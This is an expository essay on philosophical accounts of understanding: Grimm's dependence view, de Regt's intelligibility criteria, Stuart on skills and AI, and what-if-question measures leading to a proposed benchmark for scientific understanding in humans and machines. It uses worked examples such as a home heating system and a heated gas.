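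The Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces a map from Gopnik and colleagues with six variables and no particular subject. Arrows run from Z to S, Y to S, S to R, S to X, Y to X, and X to W. Suppose the map describes the heating in a house. Each variable is 1 for yes or 0 for no, and simple rules determine the values of the four variables that have arrows leading to them.

| Variable | What 1 means | Rule | Rows in the rule |
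|---|---|---|---|
| Z | The thermostat is calling for heat | None | 0 |
| Y | The electricity is on | None | 0 |
| S | The furnace is burning | 1 if Z and Y are both 1, otherwise 0 | 4 |
| R | The flue is hot | Same as S | 2 |
| X | Warm air is blowing through the ducts | 1 if S and Y are both 1, otherwise 0 | 4 |
| W | The bedroom is warm | Same as X | 2 |

A row is one line of a rule, such as "if Z is 1 and Y is 0, then S is 0". A variable with two arrows leading to it needs four rows, and a variable with one arrow needs two, so the whole map needs 12.

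On an ordinary winter evening, the thermostat is calling for heat and the electricity is on, so Z and Y are both 1. The rules imply that the other four variables are also 1. If somebody turned the thermostat down, Z would be 0, so the furnace would stop (S = 0), the flue would cool (R = 0), no warm air would blow (X = 0), and the bedroom would get cold (W = 0).

If the power fails and somebody lights the furnace by hand, Y is 0 and S is 1. The rule for S no longer applies, because someone has set S directly. The flue is hot, since R is the same as S. But warm air blows only if S and Y are both 1, so X is 0. Nothing moves the heat up from the basement, and the bedroom is cold.

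If somebody heated the flue with a blowtorch while the thermostat was down, Z would be 0 and R would be 1. No arrow leads away from R, so nothing else would change and the bedroom would stay cold. Somebody who had only noticed that the flue is hot whenever the bedroom is warm might expect the bedroom to warm up. The two normally go together only because the furnace heats both.

### Counting the what-if questions

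In each question, the examiner can hold each variable at 0, hold it at 1, or leave it alone. With six variables, that makes 3⁶ = 729 settings. In 64 of them, the examiner fixes all six variables, so there is nothing to work out. The other 665 are real questions, including the one in which the examiner leaves everything alone and asks how things actually are. The 12 rows answer all 665 if the person also knows whether the thermostat is calling for heat and whether the electricity is on, because no rule determines Z or Y when the examiner leaves them alone.

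With 20 variables there would be 3²⁰ settings, or about 3.5 billion. A candidate who dealt with one every second, nonstop, would need about 110 years. Yet if no variable depended directly on more than two others, at most 80 rows would be enough to answer every question. A person doesn't need anything like a separate memory for each answer, because a small state can support a vast range of answers. This makes the claim that understanding covers indefinitely many questions less mysterious, and it explains how someone can answer a question she has never been asked.

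The rules need fewer rows when each variable depends on fewer others. If each of the 20 variables depended on all those before it, the rules would need about a million rows. That is still far fewer than 3.5 billion, but nobody could remember them all.

The saving can be much greater when variables have more than two values. Grimm points out that Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, describes how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another. Each can have infinitely many values, so we can answer infinitely many questions with one short equation.

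Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), make a similar comparison between two imaginary computer systems that predict how far an object has fallen. One, called LOOK-UP, stores measured distances for particular times. The other, called EQUATION, calculates the distance from the formula *d* = ½*gt*². On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance, which is reflected in the measurements. But only EQUATION can give an answer for times that aren't in LOOK-UP's table. A test that used only times in the table would therefore rank the systems in the wrong order for anyone who cared about predictions for other times.

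The heating map also shows that a score can be a poor guide to how much of a map someone has. *Beyond explanation*, a later defence of the dependence view, makes a person's degree of understanding proportional to how accurate and comprehensive her model of the dependences is. The paper is not about marking, and a candidate's marks need not be proportional to how much of the map she has. Suppose that a tenant thinks warm air rises through the ducts by itself. She has missed the arrow from Y to X, which is one of only six, but she goes wrong only when somebody has cut the power, lit the furnace by hand, and not interfered with the ducts. The examiner can set the other three variables in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, so she goes wrong in 27 of the 729 settings, or fewer than 4 per cent. An examiner who chose settings at random could easily miss her mistake, but one who knew the map could test the power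 cut directly.

The count of 729 also omits some what-if questions about the heating. The map has no variable for whether the bedroom window is open or whether a bird has nested in the flue. Other questions would change the rules. If an electrician connected the fan to a battery, for example, the arrow from Y to X would disappear. Somebody who really understood the heating could handle all of these questions, but the 12 rows wouldn't help her much, and she would have to add to the map or redraw it.

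Grimm discusses a case of this kind, in which the coffee would not have spilled if someone had glued the cup to the table. He is inclined to leave glue off the map, because the context usually settles which factors are causes and which are only background conditions. That seems right unless an examiner asks about the glue. Anyone who understands why the coffee spilled can answer that question at once, so her ability extends beyond the map that an observer would normally draw for her. The 729 settings count only what one map covers, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding variables.

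Grimm suspects that how much of the map a person must have right also depends on the context. Someone who can accurately represent 40 per cent of how the House of Representatives works may count as understanding it at a cocktail party, but in an exam people would doubt that she did. Sliwa makes a similar point about smoking and lung cancer.

### Understanding without words

Grimm thinks that young children and animals understand some things too, and his evidence comes mostly from psychology. He therefore disagrees with Hills, who requires a person to explain things in her own words. He also disagrees with Pritchard, who thinks that someone who understands can find her grounds by reflecting, which makes it natural to expect that she can state them.

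In experiments by Susan Carey and her colleagues, infants between seven and ten months old saw a bean bag fly out from behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked noticeably longer if nobody was there than if somebody was. Grimm takes this to mean that the infants had inferred that someone threw the bag, and that it would not have moved like that otherwise. Gopnik showed two- and three-year-olds a machine that played music when certain blocks were on top of it. By watching and sometimes trying blocks themselves, the children worked out whether a block's shape, size or colour made the difference. Grimm adds that rats can apparently tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it, which is the same distinction as in the example of the flue and the bedroom.

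The experiments with the machine support Grimm better than the one with the bean bag. A long look shows that something violated an infant's expectation, but the infant might have that expectation simply because flying objects and people usually appear together. That expectation answers one what-if question at most. The children with the blocks had to separate several possible causes, which is much closer to using a map. Someone who denied that these children understand would have to say that understanding requires knowing the mechanism inside the machine. Grimm rejects that requirement for the same reason as in the case of the cook and the onion.

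A critic could still reserve the word "understanding" for people who can put their reasons into words, and Grimm doesn't object to distinguishing animal understanding from a more reflective kind. But if he is right that some understanding comes without words, written exams and interviews will fail to detect it. An examiner can instead give the child the blocks and ask her to start or stop the music. By trying a block or leaving it aside, she answers a what-if question.

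### Are these abilities special?

Grimm's talk of a mobile mind suggests that understanding requires something that ordinary knowledge doesn't. Khalifa and Sullivan both deny this. Khalifa holds that the abilities in question are only the reliable ones involved in knowing a correct explanation. A doctor who comes to know that a bacterium caused her patient's ulcer by ruling out painkillers as the cause has already used these abilities. Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge requires such abilities too, as in her example of the driver at the traffic light. She adds that they are not know-how, the practical kind of ability involved in knowing how to swim or ride a bicycle.

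Her last point counts against Grimm's 2010 entry, where he described grasping a system as a kind of know-how. But he used the term for both knowing how the New York subway works and knowing how to fix a computer. Only the second is a practical skill, since a person could know how the subway works without being able to repair any of it. Grimm can therefore accept what Sullivan says about know-how and keep most of his account. He also agrees with both critics that understanding is a kind of knowledge. They still disagree about whether it takes more than ordinary knowledge does.

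Morita replied in 2024 that the abilities people use to acquire knowledge are different from the abilities that make up understanding. The difference shows when someone later loses the ability. If the driver sees that the light is red and then goes blind, she still knows that it was red, because she doesn't need her eyesight to keep that knowledge. But suppose a heating engineer has a stroke and can no longer say what would happen if the fan broke or the power failed. She may still remember that the furnace heats the bedroom, but it would be strange to say that she still understands the heating.

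Sullivan could answer that keeping knowledge takes some ability too. If the driver couldn't tell from the light being red that it wasn't green, we would wonder whether she knew it was red. On this reply, the ability the engineer has lost is the same sort as the driver's, but much greater. Grimm might agree, since he suspects that nobody can really believe a "because" claim without some grasp of what depends on what. Morita's distinction still seems right about the driver's eyesight, but it doesn't show that understanding involves a new mental power, because the engineer might have needed only memory and ordinary reasoning to answer questions about the fan.

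The dispute over whether this ability is special has limited bearing on testing, because both sides expect correct answers when circumstances change. An examiner can test whether the driver knows what colour the light is by changing the light and seeing whether her answer changes too. The examiner can test whether the engineer understands the heating by leaving the furnace running and asking what would happen if the power failed.

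The two sides might still disagree about which other questions to ask. If understanding is knowing a correct explanation, and people come to know one by ruling out its rivals, a good test should include questions about the rivals. The examiner might ask the engineer how she knows that a cold bedroom is due to the fan and not a blocked duct. Grimm expects someone who understands to be able to answer what-if questions, at least in some form, but he doesn't expect her to have a reply for a critic who asks how she knows she isn't under a causal illusion. A trainee who learned the 12 rows from the engineer last night might be able to apply them to any of the 729 settings without ever having seen a furnace or knowing the evidence for a single arrow. Grimm could give her full marks for the part of the heating that the map covers, but an examiner who followed Khalifa might well mark her down.

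## Henk de Regt: understanding as skill in using an intelligible theory

A trainee who has learned the 12 rows can work out what the heating will do by applying one rule after another, but an experienced engineer often knows roughly what it will do before working it out. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science at Radboud University, puts this feel for what will happen at the centre of scientific understanding. He drew his account mostly from the history of physics and set it out in full in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). Hills and Grimm usually ask what one person grasps about one fact, whereas de Regt asks what a community of scientists can do with its theories.

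### The two criteria

The book contains one criterion for understanding a phenomenon and another for the intelligibility of a theory. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, quotes both. According to the criterion for phenomena, scientists understand a phenomenon *P* if and only if there is an explanation of *P* that

1. rests on an intelligible theory, and
2. "conforms to the basic epistemic values of empirical adequacy and internal consistency".

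A phenomenon might be the rise in pressure when someone heats a sealed can of air. De Regt counts any argument, in a broad sense, that accounts for the phenomenon as an explanation, even if it doesn't cite causes. An explanation is empirically adequate if its implications agree with observation, and internally consistent if it doesn't contradict itself. Khalifa, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that de Regt calls adequacy and consistency "values" because scientists may rank and apply them differently from case to case. They are "basic" because every scientific explanation must have both to some degree, while simplicity, for example, is optional.

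De Regt defines intelligibility as the value scientists place on the qualities of a theory that help them use it, mostly to build explanations of particular phenomena. These qualities may include simplicity, familiarity, an appeal to causes, or how easily scientists can picture what is going on. A theory can therefore be intelligible to some scientists and not to others, but whether it is intelligible to a given scientist is not a matter of opinion.

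By de Regt's other criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". The context includes the scientists' skills, which depend on their training and the period they work in. The characteristic consequences are the typical effects the theory implies, such as a rise in pressure, but not the exact size of the rise. De Regt adds that the theory needs to be intelligible in only one of its representations, so a physicist who can work with forces but not with energies can still find mechanics intelligible.

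De Regt's criterion for understanding phenomena is stated with "if and only if", but his criterion for the intelligibility of theories is stated with only "if", so recognizing a theory's consequences is sufficient but not necessary for the theory to be intelligible. He numbers the second criterion as the first of its kind but never states another. Although de Regt sometimes presents it as a test of intelligibility, Lawler concludes that it can't serve as one, because scientists who fail it may find the theory intelligible in some other way. Lawler also suggests that recognizing consequences is a manifestation of intelligibility and not a condition for it. That seems right, since a physicist who sees that a heated can may burst is using a command of the theory she already had.

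### A heated gas

De Regt and Dieks defended an earlier version of the account in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003). Their standard example is the kinetic theory of gases, which describes a gas as a vast number of molecules that move and bounce off one another and the walls of their container. The collisions with the walls produce the pressure, and the molecules' average kinetic energy is proportional to the absolute temperature.

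Heating a sealed can of air gives the molecules more energy, so they move faster. They then hit the walls harder, and more often because they cross the can in less time, so the pressure rises. A person who reasons like this has recognized a characteristic consequence of the theory without doing any arithmetic. Daniel Bernoulli reasoned in much the same way in the eighteenth century. Visionlearning's *Physical States and Properties* describes how he asked readers to imagine tiny spheres striking a movable piston, and inferred that heating the air would push the piston higher.

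The exact calculation uses the same picture. A molecule of mass *m* that bounces at speed *v* between two walls a distance *l* apart changes its momentum by 2*mv* whenever it hits one of them, and returns to that wall after a time 2*l*/*v*. It therefore exerts an average force of *mv*²/*l*. The speed enters twice, once because faster molecules hit harder and once because they hit more often. For *N* molecules moving in all directions in a volume *V*, the result, which University of Central Florida's *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws* derives, is

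*PV* = ⅓*Nmv*²,

where *P* is the pressure and *v*² is now an average over all the molecules. If the air warms from 300 to 360 kelvin (27 to 87 °C), the average of *v*² rises by 20 per cent, and so does the pressure. The typical speed rises by only about 9.5 per cent, but the molecules hit 9.5 per cent harder and 9.5 per cent more often, and 1.095 × 1.095 is about 1.2.

A student could get the 20 per cent right by putting two temperatures into a formula, with no idea what the molecules are doing. If she swapped the temperatures by mistake, she would calculate that the pressure falls to 83 per cent of what it was, and she would not notice anything odd. She might also go wrong if the can had a freely moving piston instead of a lid. The piston would rise until the air filled 20 per cent more space, and the pressure would end up where it started. The molecules would still hit 9.5 per cent harder,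 but they would strike each square centimetre about 9 per cent less often. She also might not realise that her formula applies to a football going soft on a cold night.

Hills objects that understanding doesn't require reasoning without calculation. Another student might have no feel for molecules but set up the right equation every time, for the can, the piston and the football, and work it through. It would be harsh to say that she doesn't understand why the pressure rises. De Regt doesn't have to say so, because his criterion is only a sufficient condition, but he has no other criterion that would cover her. Hills seems right that it doesn't matter whether the student calculates. The first student lacks the ability to tell what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense.

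The criterion may also be too easy to satisfy. Lawler points out that it commits de Regt to saying that someone can gain understanding by citing a correlation. In a long-standing example from the philosophy of explanation, one can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow doesn't seem to explain the height. Khalifa reports that de Regt accepts that it does in some contexts. Grimm would object, because lengthening the shadow with a lower lamp would not make the pole taller. An examiner who follows de Regt could be satisfied with correct predictions, but Grimm's view would also require asking whether lowering the lamp changes the pole's height.

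### Why intelligibility changes

Physicists have disagreed about what makes a theory intelligible. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin said that the test of whether we understand something in physics is "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" De Regt recounts in *Kelvin's dictum revived* that many of Kelvin's contemporaries agreed, but that quantum theory showed mechanical models would not work everywhere. Biologists still use them. A diagram of how a cell's parts fit together helps a biologist see how the cell behaves, and she may find it much easier to reason with than several pages of description.

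De Regt concludes that Kelvin was wrong to think that only mechanical models could make a theory intelligible. They did so for physicists who had the skills to use them, but physicists with other skills could do as well with other tools. When quantum mechanics appeared in the 1920s, one version used matrices and offered no picture of the inside of an atom, while another used wave equations of a kind that most physicists already knew. Physicists who had spent years working on waves could see much more quickly what the wave version implied.

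In every period, de Regt judges understanding by whether scientists can use the theory, although the qualities that help them use it vary. Scientists can therefore think they understand something when they don't. Kelvin, for example, could have been wrong about whether a model of wheels and springs helped him to predict anything.

Newton's theory of gravity is a harder case. Christiaan Huygens thought that bodies move one another by contact, and he could not accept that they attract one another across empty space. The philosopher Steffen Ducheyne argues that Newton and Huygens understood each other's positions, in outline and in mathematical detail, although they had different pictures of the world and disagreed about what counted as a proper explanation. He concludes that de Regt and Dieks's criterion is too strong.

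De Regt has a partial answer. If the criterion is only a sufficient condition, a case of understanding that doesn't meet it isn't a counterexample. He can also distinguish understanding a theory from using it to understand a phenomenon. Huygens, for example, could follow Newton's reasoning about gravity without agreeing that it explained why things fall.

But the case reveals a gap between de Regt's definition of intelligibility and his criterion for it. Huygens could see what followed from Newton's theory, so the theory met the criterion for being intelligible to him. It arguably didn't meet the definition, though, because he placed little value on a theory that left out the mechanism. On an exam, Huygens would have done well on questions that began "According to Newton's theory…" but might have rejected the question of why one mass attracts another.

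### Understanding without truth

In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) denies that scientific understanding requires truth, though most philosophers who write about understanding why hold that such understanding does. Scientists often understand phenomena by using models they know to be unrealistic. The simple kinetic theory, for example, assumes that molecules don't attract one another, but air could not be turned into a liquid if its molecules didn't. De Regt thinks that philosophers must either give up the requirement of truth or allow that in many cases, perhaps all, scientists do not understand the phenomena they study. He gives up the requirement, taking understanding to be a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how something will behave, and not a kind of knowledge, which would have to involve truth.

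De Regt traces the idea to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who held that theories are mental pictures with at best a partial likeness to reality. By the end of the nineteenth century, Boltzmann admitted that mechanical models no longer described the physical world realistically, but he kept using them to understand phenomena.

A realist, who thinks understanding requires theories that are at least roughly true, can reply that the physicist knows which parts of her model are false. It is true that attraction between molecules makes almost no difference to how hard air pushes on a can at ordinary pressures, so the realist can say that she understands the heated can because of what the model gets right. This reply works well for gases, but not for a theory whose basic claims are false. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and that a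 candle under a jar goes out once the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold. They could therefore predict that the candle would burn longer under a bigger jar.

The phlogiston chemists did less well with metals, which get heavier when they burn, although the chemists thought that burning released phlogiston. An examiner who asked about candles would give them full marks unless the questions also covered weight. Testing for empirical adequacy widely enough can therefore rule out many of the theories that a requirement of truth would rule out. It can't separate two theories that agree about everything observable, so an examiner would then have to decide whether to mark the explanation as well as the prediction.

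Khalifa worries that even a just-so story, invented to fit one fact, could meet de Regt's conditions, since it may be easy to follow, free of contradiction and consistent with what has been observed. De Regt can answer that an explanation must rest on a theory, which scientists can also use to explain other things. This is why he rejects intelligent design, whose principles don't help anyone build specific explanations that fit the evidence. But he accepts that psychology and sociology have only "loosely circumscribed theoretical principles", and Khalifa finds it hard to see why those are any better for building such explanations. A test has an advantage here, because an examiner can ask the storyteller to explain a new case.

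J. D. Trout, a realist, puts much more weight on accuracy than de Regt does. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that people accept explanations partly because they feel right, and that this feeling owes a lot to overconfidence and hindsight. The ancient physician Galen presumably felt he understood melancholy when he blamed it on black bile, but Trout calls such understanding counterfeit. He allows that the feeling sometimes accompanies a good explanation, as when Darwin found natural selection "so satisfactory", but holds that it is a sign of genuine understanding only when the explanation is accurate.

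De Regt agrees that feeling you understand something doesn't prove that you do, but he argues that scientists need more than accurate theories. In *The Epistemic Value of Understanding*, he claims that the pragmatic side of explanation, or how people use theories, is crucial to the aims of science. Even a true theory explains something only when someone can use it to construct an explanation.

The phrase "irrelevant, if not dangerous" is de Regt's summary of Trout's view of understanding. In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout called this a fundamental misreading, because he had distinguished genuine from counterfeit understanding and attacked only the counterfeit kind. He also thought that de Regt's emphasis on skill obscured what a scientific explanation is. His complaint about the misreading seems fair, since he had already written about genuine understanding in 2002.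 But this doesn't show that accuracy is enough for understanding. The student who calculates the right pressure without knowing what the molecules are doing has an accurate theory but doesn't understand the can's behavior.

Trout and de Regt are closer than *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* suggests when it places them at opposite ends of a spectrum. Neither trusts the feeling of understanding, and both expect an explanation to fit the evidence. They differ over cases like the phlogiston chemist, who was good at predicting how candles burn but wrong about why. De Regt can say that the chemist understood burning candles, as far as anyone at the time could check, while Trout would have to call this understanding counterfeit.

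### Testing the skill

If intelligibility depends on skills that vary, a test of it is valid only for a particular community and period. A physics examiner in Kelvin's day might have asked candidates for a mechanical model of light. Physicists of the 1930s might have failed that question, though they knew far more about light than the examiner. The examiner would have mistaken one way of making a theory intelligible for the only way. An examiner today could make the same mistake by forbidding calculators to people who have always reasoned by running simulations.

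An examiner can avoid some of this by asking for predictions and ignoring how candidates reach them. Kelvin and a physicist trained on quantum theory could both predict what happens to a heated can. But the examiner still has to choose questions that both would recognize, and many of the most interesting questions in modern physics would have meant nothing to Kelvin.

It is also unclear who should take the test. De Regt's criterion for understanding phenomena requires only that a suitable explanation exist, and Lawler objects that somebody must also have access to it. If the understanding belongs to a community, one member with access might be enough, or the number needed might depend on the group's size. One physicist failing an exam on superconductors doesn't show that physicists as a group don't understand them. Lawler adds that de Regt thinks understanding comes in degrees but doesn't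 build degrees into either criterion, so an examiner who wanted to give partial marks would need to get the scale from elsewhere.

De Regt has also argued that scientists' skilled judgment can't be reduced to an algorithm, a fixed procedure that anyone could follow without judgment. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing an earlier chapter of his, reports his view that using a theory takes skill and tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words. The gas example makes this plausible, because the simple kinetic theory doesn't specify when a physicist may ignore the attraction between molecules. A rule, such as ignoring it below a certain pressure, would fail for some gases and at some temperatures, so she would need judgment, or another rule, to decide when to trust it.

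Hempel's explanations are deductive arguments, so Khalifa thinks this part of the account amounts to saying that people need skill in deduction to understand them. He asks whether "we really need a theory of understanding to tell us that". He has a point about Hempel's explanations, but choosing which molecular forces to leave out of a model isn't deduction, and the physicist does most of the work before there is anything to deduce.

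Even if de Regt is right that no algorithm captures the skill, it may still be possible to score it. A radiologist may be unable to say how she spots a tumour on an X-ray, but a hospital can check her verdicts against biopsies. An examiner needs a way to check the candidate's results but doesn't need to know how the candidate produced them. De Regt seems to accept this, since he later helped to propose a benchmark that scores people and machines on what they can do.

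Scoring is harder when there is no independent check like a biopsy. Suppose two explanations predict the same pressures and the question is which leaves out the right details. An examiner would probably have to ask experienced physicists, and their answers would reflect the skills and standards of their community.

The claim about algorithms also doesn't show that a computer couldn't match the physicist's results. A programmer may be unable to write down the rules for reading an X-ray and still train a program on a million examples. De Regt's claim was about what scientists can state as a procedure, and a program trained on examples doesn't need anyone to state one.

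### Stuart on skills and machines

Some philosophers think that a machine could get the same results and still lack the skill. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Someone with sharper eyesight than her neighbour has a greater ability, but she did nothing to earn it and doesn't understand more than he does. The radiologist had to learn to see tumours, and she controls how she searches the image. Stuart says a person has *pragmatic understanding* of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it reliably to achieve her goals and is responsible for having gained those skills, in the sense that she deserves praise for it.

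He argues that explanatory understanding often depends on this practical kind, at least in science. To grasp an explanation, a person has to use its concepts well, and people have to learn how to use a concept like enthalpy. De Regt's account fits this argument, since he already requires scientists to have the skill to build explanations from a theory.

Stuart then argues that current AI systems don't have skills in his sense. To be responsible for something, an agent must be aware of the consequences of its actions and have control over them. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shape of a protein from its amino acids, is not aware of what a protein is. Stuart also says that algorithms are sets of rules, and that rules can't act intentionally. He concludes that AI systems can't have pragmatic understanding or the kinds of scientific understanding that depend on it. In holding that they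 can't be responsible, he follows what he takes to be the majority view in the philosophy of AI. He doesn't try to prove it, and he admits that this is controversial.

Better test results wouldn't refute this argument. Stuart accepts that some programs have abilities far beyond any human's, and objects only that nobody should praise the programs for them. If a physicist and a program gave identical answers to every possible question, he would still credit only the physicist with understanding. Hills would presumably credit both, because on her account it doesn't matter how a test-taker acquired its abilities. Stuart and Hills would also disagree about a patient who woke from an operation with all the abilities of a trained physicist.

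Stuart requires responsibility because he thinks that understanding of any kind is a praiseworthy achievement, and having ordinary eyesight isn't one. He adds that if certain abilities were enough, calculators and telescopes would get credit for an achievement too, since they can do things that people can't. But an ability theorist can exclude them without appealing to praise. A telescope, for example, can't explain anything or predict what would happen if its lens were thicker. Stuart himself weakens the link between understanding and praise when he suggests that an adult who learns a new road sign in a moment has understood it, even if the achievement is too small to deserve praise.

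His claim that rules can't act is also too quick. A recipe can't cook, but it doesn't follow that a machine running one can't. Stuart treats robotic systems such as Adam and Eve, which design and carry out experiments with some independence, as tools. Perhaps they are, but to find out, one would have to look at how they choose their experiments, not just at the definition of an algorithm.

Stuart does allow AI a part in understanding. A laboratory that uses AlphaFold can have some pragmatic understanding of how proteins fold, because the program contributes its abilities and the scientists contribute skill and take responsibility for the results. A test of what such a laboratory understands would have to let the scientists use the program.

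## Scoring understanding by the questions a person or machine can answer

Philosophers who want to measure understanding by performance usually start with the what-if questions that Grimm took from James Woodward. In 2003 Woodward argued that an explanation, unlike a mere description, tells people what would have happened if someone had changed one thing and left the rest alone. For example, a pendulum on a 5-metre string takes about 4.5 seconds to swing across and back (its period). As with the flagpole and its shadow, a physicist can calculate either the length or the period from the other, but the period depends on the length and not the reverse. Shortening the string would make the pendulum swing faster, whereas pushing the bob back and forth by hand to speed it up wouldn't shorten the string.

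Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes three ways people show that they understand something: control, prediction and explanation. A clockmaker who can repair many different faults understands clocks better than one who can only wind them. An astronomer can't adjust a planet's orbit, but she understands it better if she can predict the planet's position in a wider range of circumstances. Somebody might control and predict things without being able to say how, so Ylikoski adds that science also requires explanation. He takes explanations to be answers to what-if questions, so his rough measure of understanding is the number and diversity of such questions a person can answer.

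The diversity of the questions matters as much as their number. Someone with a formula could give the pendulum's period for a thousand different lengths, but she would be answering much the same question each time. The history of astronomy has a more serious example. Wilkenfeld (2015), in *MUDdy understanding*, points out that Copernicus's sun-centred system at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older, earth-centred one. A test on planetary positions would therefore have favoured the astronomers who wrongly put the earth at the centre. A question about what Venus would look like through a telescope would have favoured the Copernicans, because Venus could never appear nearly full on Ptolemy's arrangement, and Galileo later saw that it does. But nobody had a telescope in Copernicus's day, so an examiner could not have marked the answers.

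### Why not ask people whether they understand?

Ylikoski argues that people already judge whether somebody understands by how she performs, rather than by guessing what is in her head. A mechanic may have a vivid mental picture of an engine, but if all her repairs fail, her customers will conclude that the picture is wrong.

It would be much easier to ask the mechanic how well she understands engines. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how far such answers can be trusted. As Ylikoski describes the procedure, participants first learned to rate their own knowledge on a seven-point scale, then rated how well they knew the workings of a large set of devices and systems. Next they explained in detail how some of these worked, and after each explanation they rated their original knowledge again. They rated it a third time after trying to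 answer questions that experts considered central to understanding the device, and a fourth time after reading a short expert explanation.

In several studies, participants rated their own understanding much lower as they went along, and many were surprised by how little they knew. Keil calls this the illusion of depth of understanding. It was mostly confined to explanations. People rated their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories quite accurately, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result.

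Keil suggests several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand devices. A person looking at a bicycle can see how the pedals connect to the chain, and may think she knows this from memory when she is only seeing it. She may also know what the brakes are for and assume she knows how they work. People seldom have to explain devices in full, so they rarely find out that they can't. It is also hard to tell in advance what a complete explanation would contain.

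A fall in someone's ratings doesn't show that the last rating is accurate, because a person who is bad at explaining, like Sliwa's Julie, might lose confidence after a clumsy attempt and underrate her own understanding. But the experiments show that a person's first answer to "How well do you understand this?" is a poor substitute for asking her to do something. The experiments were on ordinary people, but Ylikoski suspects that scientists are prone to the same illusion, partly because they can't check their explanations against an expert's when nobody yet knows the answer.

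### Counting what a person can do with a model

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* that the number and precision of the correct what-if inferences a person can make determine how much she understands. They add that some inferences count for more than others, because some aspects of a phenomenon are more important in theory or in practice.

The measure has been applied to scientists who use models, such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In this model, two kinds of residents live on the squares of a checkerboard and move to an empty square when they don't like the mix of their neighbours. The outcome is easy to predict if everyone wants to be in the majority, but few people could work out in their heads what happens if residents mind only when fewer than a third of their neighbours are like them. A few residents move, which changes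 the mix for others, who then move too, and the board usually ends up highly segregated although nobody wanted that.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski attribute the understanding of segregation to the sociologist and her computer together, rather than to the sociologist alone. They say one can find out what the model adds by comparing the correct inferences she makes with it and without it. The same comparison can reveal an illusion of understanding. If the model makes her more confident but no more accurate about what would happen in Chicago, it has added nothing to her understanding of Chicago. This is a real risk because the simple model leaves out factors such as discrimination by estate agents and differences in income.

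Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also break the quality of an explanation into five parts: how little it depends on background conditions, how precise it is about the outcome, how accurate it is, how well it fits with other knowledge, and how easily people can reason with it. Improving one can make another worse. The checkerboard model applies to many cities and is easy to use, but it can't predict how segregated any of them will be. A single score for understanding has to weigh these parts against one another, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski don't specify how much each should count.

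Counting correct inferences leads to what they call the problem of accidental understanding. If a completely wrong model happened to give the right answers, its user would seem to understand. They reply that a model represents something just to the extent that people can use it to draw correct conclusions, so a model that kept giving correct answers to what-if questions would not be completely wrong. This is plausible if the answers cover a wide range, but less plausible for a short run of questions, where a bad model might be lucky. They concede that a lasting accident is logically possible, though they know of no case.

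### Reliable problem-solving

Newman, whose aeroplane example raised doubts about how much Hills demands, says in *Theoretical Understanding in Science* (2015) that a scientist understands a theory if and only if she can reliably use its principles to solve qualitative problems, which call for a grasp of the concepts and little or no calculation. One of his examples is what would happen to the earth if the sun collapsed into a black hole. The earth would stay in its orbit, because the black hole would have roughly the same mass as the sun and be just as far away, so its gravitational pull on the earth would be roughly the same. Many people instead imagine the earth falling in.

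Like de Regt, he prefers such problems to calculations. He cites research in which physics students did almost as well as their teachers on mathematical problems but very badly on qualitative ones.

He also prefers them to why-questions. If an examiner asks why a cannonball and a tennis ball dropped from the same height land together, a beginner can say "because of Newton's law of gravitation" after seeing a few similar examples. If the examiner asks which ball lands first, the student has to see that the heavier ball's mass cancels out. This is a fair criticism of bare answers to why-questions, but an examiner could ask the beginner to explain further. Students could also answer the second question from memory, since many people have heard that the balls land together.

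Newman uses "reliably" to mean that the scientist gets a high proportion of problems right in the long run, so one poor performance doesn't count against her. The problems should be about as hard as an average expert could handle. He admits this is circular, because an expert is someone who understands the theory, but he doubts the circularity is vicious. It still means that an examiner must already have some way to identify experts.

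Newman would mark a scientist down for regularly choosing the wrong principle when solving problems, even if the solutions somehow came out right. An examiner who sees only the final answers can't tell which principles were chosen, so under Newman's account candidates would need to show their working.

### A framework for people and machines

These proposals give a measure without a test. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, set out to supply one. De Regt is among them, and they start from his criteria for understanding phenomena and for intelligible theories. But whereas his criterion for phenomena requires only that a suitable explanation exist, they ask what a particular person or machine can do, and they replace his "if and only if" with a matter of degree. On their framework, how well an agent understands a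 phenomenon depends on how far it

1. has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon;
2. can produce explanations of it that are consistent and fit the evidence;
3. can draw "a broad range of relevant, correct counterfactual inferences" about it.

Here, "representation" means that the agent can get the relevant information, whether from memory, a database or the internet. The word is a little misleading, because on this account understanding does not depend on what is inside the agent.

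They propose a kind of question for each part. *What-questions* ask for information, such as the charge of the electron. *Why-questions* ask for explanations, and can concern a single fact (why is charge conserved?), a contrast (why did this patient get better rather than that one?) or a resemblance (why do hedgehogs and bears both hibernate?). An examiner can make memorized answers less useful by choosing unusual contrasts. *What-if questions*, which they call w-questions, ask what would happen, or would have happened, under other conditions.

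Some what-if questions change a quantity already in the model. For a weight bouncing on a spring, an examiner might ask how a stiffer spring would change the period. Other questions bring in something from outside the model, such as the spring breaking. Barman and colleagues consider the second kind more general and suggest using it to make a test more demanding.

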